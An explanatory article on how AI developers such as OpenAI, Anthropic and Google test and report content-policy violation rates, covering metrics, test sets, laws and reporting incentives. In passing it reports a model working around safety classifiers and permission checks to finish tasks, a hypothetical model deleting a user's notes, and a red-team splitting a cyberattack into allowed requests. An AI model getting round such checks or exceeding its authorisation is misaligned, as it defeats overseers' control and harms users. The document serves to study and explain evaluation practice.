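# How AI developers measure and report outputs that break their content policies

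## What a content-policy evaluation is

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, keep written rules on what those models may not produce. A content-policy evaluation tests how often a model breaks these rules. The developer sends the model a set of prompts, many of which invite forbidden content, and counts the responses that break the policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run such tests before they release a model and publish at least some of the results in a document called a system card or model card.

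### Policies and categories

Developers divide a content policy into categories and usually give each category its own score. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists six categories in Google's policy for its Gemini models: child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content (such as promoting suicide), harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The main results table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has eight rows, none for medical advice, so an answer that counts as a violation at one company may be acceptable at another.

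A category is also narrower than its name suggests. OpenAI's "gore" row covers only graphic or gratuitously gory content. OpenAI tests violent roleplay and help with violent acts separately, under "violent illicit behavior". Before the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI labelled the gore row "violence", so a reader could easily have taken a poor score there as a sign that the model would help attackers.

### From prompt to score

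Suppose a developer's policy forbids the model from revealing the ending of a mystery novel. An employee of the developer writes a test prompt in which a user says she is halfway through *The Lamp at Harrow Pier*, cannot stand the suspense, and wants to know who killed the lighthouse keeper.

If the model under test names the harbourmaster in its response, that response is a violation. If it declines to answer, or discusses the clues in the chapters she has already read without revealing the ending, the response is a safe completion. This term covers any response that stays within policy, whether the model refuses, helps in part or helps fully.

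Next a grader compares the response with the text of the policy and labels it a violation or not. The grader can be a person or a classifier. For the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) it was another language model, and graders of every kind make some mistakes. The developer repeats the process for, say, 500 spoiler prompts and finds 20 violations. Then:

violation rate = violations ÷ responses graded = 20 ÷ 500 = 4%

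published score = 1 − violation rate = 0.96

Developers mostly publish the second number, under various names. OpenAI called it "not_unsafe" in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 cards and "safe completion rate" in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls it the "harmless response rate", the share of prompts to which the model responded without facilitating the requested harm.

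These scores are easier to interpret as violation rates. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the violations, even though the score barely changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family, scored 0.982 on hate and 0.708 on gore, so its violation rates were 1.8% and 29.2%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places ahead of the user's message), so about one response in nineteen was a violation. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind published only the change from the previous model, which isn't enough to calculate a violation rate.

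What counts as one item varies too. In Anthropic's single-turn test, an item is one prompt and one response. In its multi-turn test, an item is a whole conversation, in which another model plays a user who pushes towards a harmful outcome over several messages. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on these measures. It would also refuse to tell our reader who wrote *The Lamp at Harrow Pier*, which the policy allows. Refusing allowed requests is called over-refusal, and developers usually measure it with a second set of prompts that sound sensitive but are fine to answer. Anthropic's benign set covers the same 16 policy areas and seven languages as its harmful set. Fable 5.1 declined none of the benign prompts when run without a system prompt, and 0.34% of them on the claude.ai website. The violation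 rate and the over-refusal rate belong together because a developer can lower either one by letting the other rise.

### Why the choice of prompts matters so much

A violation rate is a conditional probability: the chance of a violation *given* prompts of the kind in the test. Write *v*(*x*) for the probability that the model's response to prompt *x* is a violation, and *D*(*x*) for the share of the prompts that are *x*. The violation rate is then

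*R* = Σ *D*(*x*) · *v*(*x*)

summed over all the prompts. The *v* part describes the model (strictly, the model in a particular set-up, as judged by a particular grader). The *D* part describes a choice that somebody made about what to ask. Swap easy prompts for hard ones and *R* goes up, although nobody has touched the model.

OpenAI deliberately built the test set behind the GPT-5.6 figures around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns in the card that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The 29.2% for gore is therefore the error rate on these difficult cases. It does not mean that 29.2% of ChatGPT conversations, or even of those about violent films, contain gore.

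### Three rates that are easy to confuse

System cards report three different quantities that readers could take to mean "how often the model breaks the rules". One is the violation rate on a test set, described above.

Another is the success rate of deliberate attacks. An attack here is usually a jailbreak, a prompt that someone has designed to get around the model's training to refuse. There are at least two ways to count successes, and they give very different numbers. One is to divide successful attacks by attempts, as OpenAI did in an August 2026 addition to the GPT-5.6 card on prompt injection, a related kind of attack in which the attacker tries to override the instructions a model is working under. The other is to give the attacker a budget of *n* attempts and count the model as robust only if it withstands every one. OpenAI used this stricter count for the multi-turn jailbreak tests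 of GPT-6 Astra. If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the attacker gets through at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (*p*), the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 40%. This calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes that attempts are independent, while a real attacker learns from each failure. Even so, an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts.

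The last of the three is prevalence, the share of responses in ordinary use that are violations. It tends to be tiny, because most people never ask for anything the policy forbids, and developers usually report it per 100,000 responses. They can measure it on live traffic after release or forecast it before release with deployment simulation, in which the unreleased model responds to past user conversations.

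One model can have very different values on the three. Here is an invented case:

| Quantity | What the developer looked at | What it found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate on a test set | 1,000 hard prompts | 100 violations | 10% |
| Attack success rate | 200 forbidden goals, up to ten attempts at each | 80 goals reached | 40% |
| Prevalence | 1,000,000 responses in ordinary use | 100 violations | 0.01% (10 per 100,000) |

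These figures are consistent with each other. If one ordinary prompt in a thousand is as hard as the test prompts, and the other 999 almost never lead to a violation, then prevalence is a thousandth of 10%, or 0.01%. The 40% is the chance of at least one violation in ten attempts at 5% each. A critic who writes that the model breaks its rules 10% of the time and a company spokesman who says it does so in one response in ten thousand could both be quoting correct numbers about the same model. Even at a prevalence of 0.01%, a service that gave a billion responses a day would produce 100,000 violations daily.

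Published violation rates on test prompts can be much higher than the forecast prevalence of violations. For sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol's violation rate on the hard prompts was 5.2%, roughly 75 times the prevalence of about 0.07% that OpenAI forecast. For harassment, the forecast was 8.6 per 100,000 conversation turns. The closest test set combines hate and harassment, and its violation rate was 1.8%, about 200 times the forecast. This second ratio is approximate because the two categories match only loosely. I don't expect any single factor to convert test scores into prevalence.

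### How these tests differ from capability and alignment tests

System cards contain other safety tests, and two kinds in particular get mixed up with content-policy evaluations.

Tests of dangerous capability measure whether the model *can* do something, such as break into a computer network or guide someone through making a biological weapon. In the spoiler example, such a test would measure whether the model can identify who killed the lighthouse keeper. Google DeepMind reports these results in a separate table. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges in an older set, but solved none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the "critical capability level", its threshold for that risk.

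A refusal counts as a pass in a content-policy test, but in a capability test it prevents the tester from learning what the model could have done. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, and one use for them is to avoid this problem. It used one to test how well Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign. A weak model may also do well on a content-policy test simply because it does not know the forbidden answer.

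Alignment tests check whether the model acts against the instructions or intentions of the people it works for. In a typical content violation, the model goes along with a request for something forbidden, whereas in a typical alignment failure, the user asks for something ordinary and the model does something nobody authorised. Suppose a librarian asks the model to catalogue mystery novels, and it deletes her reading notes to save space. This is bad behaviour even though the model reveals no spoilers. Anthropic found real cases of this general type when it monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task.

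The boundary is less clear when models act as agents, using tools and taking actions as well as writing text. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended its safe-completion tests to cover the model's actions, for instance when a user asks an agent to help commit fraud. These tests still belong with content policy because the problem starts with the user's request. Chapter headings don't reliably show which tests are about content policy. The "Model Safety" chapter of the GPT-5.6 card contains the content scores, but it also contains a test unrelated to forbidden content, which checks whether the model avoids overwriting a user's files.

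### From model cards to system cards

The practice of publishing test results alongside a model goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), in which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, evaluation data and metrics, results and known limits. They took the idea partly from the electronics industry, where components come with datasheets. Their main worry was that a model could work well on average but badly for some groups of people, as commercial face recognition had for darker-skinned women, so they wanted results broken down by group. Their two worked examples were a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Both are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and they were not yet dealing with models that could write toxic comments themselves.

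OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in 2023, and later described its red teaming of GPT-4o (people probing a model for failures before release) as building on prior work that included that card. By August 2025, when the GPT-5 card came out, recent models were scoring almost perfectly on OpenAI's standard content-policy test, and the company said it would soon stop publishing those results in favour of results from a harder test.

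The cards of 2026 are much longer than two pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, is 319 pages long. The September card for their successors has more than 200 pages, 18 of them in the chapter with the content-policy results. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI starts the safe-completion results on page 7, alignment on page 20, and "preparedness", its name for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, on page 71. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published that November, is divided the same way. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review of that card by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, has twenty headings, one of which is "Model Safety and Behavior". Google DeepMind has stayed closer to the original format. Its Gemini 3 Pro card is eight pages long, and a separate report gives the details of the capability tests.

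The newer cards also change after publication. Anthropic corrected its June card two days after releasing it. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card several times in September 2026, once to replace health-test scores that a misconfiguration had distorted. OpenAI also lists addenda alongside full cards on its *Deployment safety* page. Anyone who quotes a figure from a card should note which version it came from.

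## Why developers publish the results

Most large AI developers publish at least some information about how often their models break content policies. Possible reasons include promises to governments, legal duties, demand from business customers, press and public pressure, fear of lawsuits, and the developers' own stated aims. Each reason would lead to a different pattern of reporting. For example, a company that reports because of a promise should cover what it promised to cover, while one that reports because journalists keep asking about teenagers should cover teenagers in detail.

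Promises and laws largely explain why developers publish system cards and why so much of the content concerns weapons and cyberattacks. They explain much less about the scores for hate, gore or self-harm, most of which developers publish voluntarily.

### Promises to governments

At the White House in July 2023, Google and six other AI companies pledged to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes the terms, which say the reports should cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, "societal risks such as fairness and bias", and the results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). That October, Google and others agreed to a G7 code of conduct that committed them to report their systems' capabilities, limitations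 and appropriate uses. In Seoul in May 2024, they promised to be open about their safety evaluations, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

These pledges do not fully explain why developers publish results. Under the pledges alone, developers would publish a card for each frontier model and nothing for the rest. They could also say very little about content, since the pledges don't list categories or set a format or deadline.

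Some developers do more than they promised. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Haiku 5.5 as "not at the frontier" in its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards, yet the model has its own card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on challenging prompts and on users under 18, although neither model is the company's flagship. xAI, which signed in Seoul but was not part of the White House pledge, also publishes model cards. Other developers, or the same ones at other times, have done less than they promised, or less than critics thought they had promised.

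### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, in late March 2025 without a model card. On April 2 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told *Fortune* that the model had gone through pre-release testing and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still had not published a card. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes that test AI models had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro.

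Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model's release, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". It still called the model a preview and promised a more detailed technical report when the final version came out. It said it would publish fuller safety reports "once per model family".

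Google had not technically broken the pledges, since they set no deadline. But members of the public were already using the preview, and Google was making the model widely available to American college students without having published any safety results. According to Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, Google had either released the model before finishing its tests or was holding back finished results until the full release. Nobody outside the company could tell which. Bankston also objected to the "once per model family" rule, because developers often train a model further for a special purpose such as coding, and the new version can behave very differently from the one they tested.

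OpenAI's reporting also had delays and gaps that spring. It had published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool. It then released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was "not a frontier model", while advertising it as more capable than GPT-4o. That exemption matches the wording of the White House pledge quite closely. A wish to inform users explains it less well, because they had as much reason to want results for GPT-4.1 as for o3, for which OpenAI published a report the same week.

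### GPT-5.4 Pro

A year later, a similar complaint concerned what counts as a model. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-5.4, Thinking and Pro, on March 5, 2026, and published the *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) the same day. The card's content results included OpenAI's forecast that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with the company's harassment policy, which is about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. The card covered only Thinking, and Pro, which is slower and much more expensive, had no results of its own.

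Mahajan and a co-author (2026) objected to this in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art). They were concerned about the precedent, though they thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's system-level safeguards. They had come across the problem with an earlier version, when they accidentally spent $6,000 testing GPT-5.2 Pro on biology questions instead of the cheaper Thinking model. The scores were surprisingly high, and they found no published safety results for Pro to check them against.

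Readers replied that GPT-5.4 did have a system card, the one for Thinking, and that the opening of the post obscured this. Their more substantial point was that Pro is probably not a separate model. It seems to run the same model several times on each question and select the best attempt. OpenAI had said that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, and had referred readers to the o3 card. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI explained that it had not rerun its safety tests for the Pro setting because the results for the ordinary one were "strong proxies".

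Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post but still recommended that a small independent team test such systems after release. OpenAI's own practice gave them a good argument. The company did repeat its biology tests for GPT-5 Pro, because extra computation can raise scores and the model was already near a risk threshold.

The complaint was about dangerous capabilities, but the same question arises for content policy. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer to a certain prompt 1% of the time, and a Pro setting draws eight independent answers and shows the user one of them. If the selection step always avoided violations when it could, the user would see one only when all eight answers were violations, which would practically never happen. If it always preferred them, the rate would be

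1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

A sensible selection step should end up near the bottom of this range, but testing the ordinary model can't confirm this. OpenAI's next card, for GPT-5.5, also covers GPT-5.5 Pro, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI publishes GPT-5.5 system card*.

### What the law requires

Since 2025, developers have faced binding rules in addition to the promises they made, but these rules mostly concern severe risks. None of the laws described below requires a developer to publish how often its model produces hate speech, sexual content or encouragement of self-harm.

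Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, requires developers to prepare technical documentation that includes their evaluation results. They give this to regulators on request, and give a different set of documents to companies that build products on their models. The only thing the article requires them to publish is a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, such as adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents, but these reports also go to the authorities.

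Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Those who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An appendix mentions public mental health and hateful or violent content among the further risks they might identify. Signatories send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

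California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and can form part of a system card. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so a model's tendency to produce racist jokes would not qualify.

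If this law had existed in spring 2025, Google would probably have had to publish something alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the act, making a model available to third parties counts as deploying it. The main exception is access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model. It is less clear whether the act's requirement applies to GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI released it after the act took effect, but a setting that uses more computation on the same underlying model may not count as new or substantially modified.

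New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also concerns catastrophic harm. Starting in January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Rules on chatbots and minors come closer to the everyday categories. Under California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, operators of companion chatbots (systems that can sustain something like a human relationship with a user) must have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. From July 2027, they must also report to the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That count rises when more distressed people use the product, even if every response they get is faultless, so it can't be read as a violation rate.

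China regulates these categories most directly. Under the 2024 technical standard TC260-003, developers test their services on questions about 31 risks, including several kinds of discrimination, and at least 90% of the sampled responses must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Developers submit the results to the authorities but do not have to publish them.

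American cards already show some effect of the new laws. Anthropic says its card for Claude Mythos Preview covers tests under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which explains how the company complies with California's act. But content scores predate these duties. OpenAI included them in the GPT-5 card in August 2025, before the California legislature passed the act.

### Customers, critics and lawsuits

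A business that builds a product on someone else's model has an interest in these scores because it will be blamed if, for example, its chatbot insults people. There is little direct evidence that business customers have caused developers to publish, but some of the reporting seems aimed at them. Anthropic reports separate results for the model as outside developers receive it, without added instructions, and for its own claude.ai website. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) advises developers who need truthful answers to keep the model's reasoning switched on and to add an instruction to be honest.

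A customer choosing between suppliers would want to see how their models perform on the same test. Anthropic publishes such a comparison for prompt injection, including other companies' models. For content policy, developers mostly compare a new model with their own earlier ones, which helps a customer decide whether to upgrade but not whether to switch suppliers. Large customers can also run their own tests or ask for results privately, so their demand doesn't necessarily lead developers to publish.

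There is better evidence that developers publish because of press and public pressure. In May 2025 OpenAI launched a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with its models' results on harmful content, jailbreaks and false statements. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* presented the hub as a response to claims that the company was not taking safety seriously. OpenAI said that system cards give results only at launch, while the hub would let it share them "on an ongoing basis". Both explanations may be true, since the hub launched only a month after the row over GPT-4.1 began.

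To some extent, new categories appear soon after new scandals, as they would if public concern drove reporting. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Two months later OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. By September 2026, in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI was reporting six separate scores for users under 18, none of them required by the laws above: sexual content, gore, self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

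Anthropic also seems to choose its highlights based on the news. The summary for Haiku 5.5, which came out a month before the US midterm elections, features a test with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. The model handled every harmful request safely and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones. The summary for Opus 5.5 covers disordered eating instead.

Fear of liability is hard to separate from public pressure, since the same tragedy can lead to both headlines and a lawsuit. A developer can use published tests to show a court that it took care, but a plaintiff can use them to show that the developer knew its model sometimes failed. A company worried mainly about giving plaintiffs evidence would publish vague results or none. OpenAI publishes failure rates for individual categories, so this worry evidently does not determine what it publishes. Lawyers may have written OpenAI's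 warnings that its test scores do not represent ordinary use, but the warnings are also correct, so they are weak evidence of motive.

### What the developers say they want

xAI explains its purpose most fully. In the Grok 4 Fast card, it writes that transparency can help developers coordinate their safety work, help governments pass sensible laws, and keep the public informed. OpenAI describes its site more modestly, as a place to share its technical work on making its systems safe.

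Developers with these aims would be expected to publish detailed results, but xAI reports only one combined answer rate for the 12 prohibited activities on its card, which range from child sexual exploitation to cyberattacks. That rate was 0.00, with a safety policy included in the system prompt. It would be hard for another developer to use this number to coordinate with xAI, or for a legislator to learn from it which activity is hardest to prevent. Anthropic's political even-handedness test fits the stated aims better. It has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and Anthropic has made it open source, so other developers can run it on their own models.

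Publishing also takes little extra work, because developers already need these scores before launch to decide whether a model is ready. OpenAI said it uses the results on its hub internally when making decisions about deployment. A company still needs a motive to publish, but a fairly weak one might be enough.

Developers also publish unflattering results. OpenAI forecast that sexual-content violations would be about 40% more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, used without added instructions, did slightly worse than its predecessor, Opus 5, on single requests about disordered eating, with a harmless response rate of 95.64% against 96.89%. When OpenAI disclosed that jailbreak resistance had fallen in the GPT-6.2 models, Mowshowitz credited it for reporting this plainly. A company that published only to advertise would have left such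 results out, although outsiders can't see what a developer may have omitted.

### Who publishes what

According to Kahn and Nolan, the model card for Meta's Llama 4 was about as short as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and also drew criticism from safety experts. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported content results for its R1 model in the supplement to a paper in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. The table describes one recent set of documents from each company. These companies release new models every few months, so the table is a better guide to their habits than to their latest releases.

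| Developer | Documents | Content covered | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 | Main policy categories, plus six for users under 18 | A score for each category, beside earlier OpenAI models |
| Anthropic | System cards and summaries, September and October 2026 | 16 policy areas | Overall harmless response and over-refusal rates, plus rates for topics such as elections and disordered eating |
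| Google | Gemini 3 Pro card, November 2025 | Six policy categories | Change from the previous model, with no absolute rates |
| xAI | Grok 4 Fast card, September 2025 | 12 serious crimes and other prohibited activities; not hate speech or harassment | One answer rate for all 12 together |
| Meta | Llama 4 card, April 2025 | Child safety, weapons and cyberattacks | Description of the tests, with no violation rates |
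| DeepSeek | Supplement to the R1 paper, September 2025 | Discrimination, illegal acts, harmful behaviour and ethics | Rates of unsafe responses and refusals for each group, beside other companies' models |

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all made the White House pledge, and California's act applies to all four if their models are large enough. Pledges and laws therefore can't explain why OpenAI publishes a score for each category while Google publishes only the change from its last model. DeepSeek did not join the White House or Seoul pledges, yet it is the only one of the six that publishes its content results alongside its competitors'. Peer review may partly explain why DeepSeek includes this comparison.

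## Which categories and prompts are tested

The six developers in the table above test different subjects, and where the subjects match, they use different prompts. Both choices affect the score. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model did better on "a set of evals [evaluations] someone built". Whoever builds the set has to decide which subjects it includes, how hard the prompts are, and when to replace them.

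### Three category lists

Some of Google's six categories for Gemini are broader than OpenAI's eight or Anthropic's 16. For example, Google counts promoting suicide as dangerous content, while the other two companies test it separately. Anthropic's categories include illegal substances, disordered eating and targeted violence.

The lists also define categories differently. OpenAI's gore category concerns what appears in the text, while some of Anthropic's areas concern what the user is trying to do, such as track somebody or run an influence operation. A response that serves one of these purposes can look ordinary to a reviewer who sees only the response. In Anthropic's newest test on influence operations, for example, a simulated user may ask the model to debug code, classify posts or edit copy.

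Google's list covers medical advice, while OpenAI's longer one does not. OpenAI tests health answers in another chapter of the card, using HealthBench, a benchmark that gives points for good answers as well as safe ones. A longer list therefore does not mean a stricter policy, but the lists affect how much each subject counts towards an average and how easily a reader can spot a failure.

### Merging, renaming and adding categories

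In August 2025 OpenAI was using finer categories than it does now. The GPT-5 card has separate scores for threatening and non-violent hate, and for sexual content involving minors and exploitative sexual content. The separate scores showed that gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, handled threatening hate worse than its predecessor GPT-4o, by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI noted that its o4-mini model performed similarly, with a score of 0.724, which means violations in more than a quarter of the test conversations.

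Eleven months later, in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged hate and harassment into a single evaluation because the two overlapped. This makes some sense, since a message that threatens a neighbour because of her religion is both hateful and harassing. With separate evaluations, a model that helps write it could be marked down twice for the same weakness.

But merging can also hide a weakness. Suppose threatening hate makes up a quarter of the prompts in a merged category, and a model scores 0.72 on those and 0.95 on the rest:

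merged score = 0.25 × 0.72 + 0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 0.89

With the categories merged, a reader would see a violation rate of 11% but not the 28% rate for threatening hate that the finer categories would have shown. Readers also can't compare GPT-5.6 Sol's merged score of 0.982 with older scores for hate or harassment alone.

OpenAI also renamed the gore row in that card, a less disruptive change. The underlying evaluation stayed the same, so the row continues the old series.

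Adding a category can lower a developer's headline score. Anthropic added illegal substances to its tests for Claude Mythos Preview. To see how much one category can matter, take a test with 15 equally weighted categories and a model that is perfect in 14 of them but fails 25% of the prompts in the last:

overall score = (14 × 100% + 75%) ÷ 15 ≈ 98.3%

The bad category lowers the model's overall score by only 1.7 points. A drop that small is easy to overlook, but it is large compared with the usual differences between models. Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 97.84% for Mythos Preview and 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6, a gap of 1.43 points. With 15 equal categories, a gap of that size could mean that Mythos Preview was slightly worse in all of them, or that it matched Opus 4.6 in 14 and failed about 21 percentage points more often in the other. A new category can even create a gap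 between two identical models if the developer takes the older model's score from the old test.

Claude Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67% through the API, the interface that outside developers use, compared with 96.34% for Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If the 16 areas carry equal weight, and illegal substances account for more than half of the 1.67-point difference, Fable 5.1 failed at least 13 percentage points more often than Opus 5 in that area.

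In the failures, Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details as harm reduction. In one scenario, it declined to name a dose for an injection but described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic says its grading here is deliberately conservative, and that many of the responses it marked down actively discouraged drug use. A good part of the drop therefore depends on where the company draws the line between harm reduction and help with taking drugs. Someone who saw only the overall 94.67% would probably imagine worse failures.

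### What the prompts look like

Developers test models with several kinds of prompt, and a model can do very well on one kind and badly on another. The policy against spoiling *The Lamp at Harrow Pier* can illustrate these kinds.

Some tests use single requests that are plainly harmful, so the model has only one clear message to judge. These prompts are the easiest to write and usually the easiest to pass. For example, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 99.90% of the time to single requests about child safety through the API.

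Some requests are ambiguous. A user who asks, "My book club meets tonight. What should we say about the last chapter?" may have finished the book or may want to avoid reading it. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks for the appropriate dose of a drug and means no harm, but could be hurt by a wrong answer.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built sets of conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals harmful intent, but the conversation as a whole can. A model is therefore unlikely to pass by reacting to alarming words. OpenAI ran these prompts with and without "safety context", a system-level safeguard that combines warning signs from across a user's conversations. It reports significant gains on all of these sets.

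Some tests use multi-turn conversations, in which a user can spread a request over several messages. For example, the user might ask for a list of suspects, then for their alibis, and then for the model to cross off everyone who is innocent. Anthropic's policy experts describe the simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. The influence-operations test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Anthropic counts partial help towards a harmful goal as a failure, even if the model later stops helping.

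Multi-turn tests can produce very different results from single-request tests. On child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved inappropriately at some point in 16% of multi-turn conversations through the API, give or take 6 points, compared with 0.1% of single requests.

The extra chances to fail in a conversation explain little of the difference. If each turn had an independent 0.1% chance of failure, a ten-turn conversation would fail about 1% of the time, and reaching 16% would take about 174 turns. The simulated users must therefore be asking harder questions, or their earlier messages must be making the questions harder.

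Anthropic reports that in the transcripts, Fable 5.1 sometimes accepted an academic or protective reason for asking about grooming, then gave specific details of the tactics abusers use. The company does not think these details would meaningfully help an abuser, because they already appear in literature written to protect children. Older Claude models scored between 86% and 89%, and the margins of error are too wide to show that Fable 5.1 was worse. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 passed every conversation.

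In other areas, Anthropic reports multi-turn results for Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1. It did about as well as Mythos 5 overall, but worse on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Reviewers noticed that it sometimes helped before it was clear what the user wanted, and sometimes gave in after first refusing. In some cases it stopped at a sensible point, as when it helped write messages for a social-media campaign but would not produce the posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. Anthropic warns against comparing multi-turn scores between areas because each has its own grading rules.

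Even a multi-turn test misses a user who spreads a request over several conversations. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, used a similar approach when it tried to make Fable 5.1 help with cyberattacks. Anthropic reports that in ten sessions, the testers split a task into requests that the company's policy allows, and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one with the help of a second, less capable model. No single response from Fable 5.1 clearly broke the policy, so a violation rate would not reflect the problem.

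A developer can also build a **challenge set** from prompts of any of these kinds, chosen because they are hard. In the spoiler case, a developer might search old conversations for questions that led earlier models to name the harbourmaster, and build a test from them. OpenAI's main content scores now come from a challenge set.

One of OpenAI's tests changes the form of the request as well, so that text and images together ask for something forbidden.

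### When a test becomes too easy

By August 2025, OpenAI's models had almost perfect scores on its Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, and OpenAI wrote that the test "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes". For example, gpt-5-thinking scored slightly lower than the older o3 on prompts about personal data, which OpenAI attributed to noise. It scored slightly higher than o3 on a related category, restricted personal data, but OpenAI found that this difference was not statistically significant.

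When violations are rare, developers need many prompts to measure the difference between two models reliably. If one model fails 0.2% of prompts and its successor fails 0.1%, a test of 1,000 prompts would be expected to produce only two violations from the first and one from the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need roughly 23,500 prompts per model. If harder prompts raised the failure rates to 20% and 10%, about 200 per model would be enough.

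OpenAI's replacement, the Production Benchmarks, draws on real use. Like the old set, it covers several languages, but most of its items are multi-turn conversations. OpenAI introduced it with ChatGPT agent and described it in the GPT-5 card as "representative of production data". In the 2026 cards, OpenAI changed this to "representative of challenging examples from production data", which is more accurate because it had deliberately made the set difficult.

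The harder set revealed the problem with threatening hate in gpt-5-main. The model also performed significantly worse on exploitative sexual content, but significantly better at handling requests for help with violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual responses and agreed that they broke the policy, but judged them to be of low severity, which a violation rate does not measure.

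A test can become obsolete quickly. On "Connectors", OpenAI's test of prompt injection, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.649, GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.971, GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.998 and GPT-5.5 1.000. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had dropped the test and a harder companion on search and function-calling because recent models had saturated both. The score on one of the replacement tests, which measures whether users can override higher-priority instructions, was already 99.99%.

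Claude Opus 4.5 gave a harmless response to 99.78% of the single harmful requests, and Anthropic then introduced harder test sets in the card for Opus 4.6. Because Anthropic has changed its tests since the Opus 4.5 result, including by adding requests about illegal substances, we can learn very little about the models by comparing that result with the 94.67% for Fable 5.1, even though the measured violation rate is 24 times as high (5.33%, up from 0.22%).

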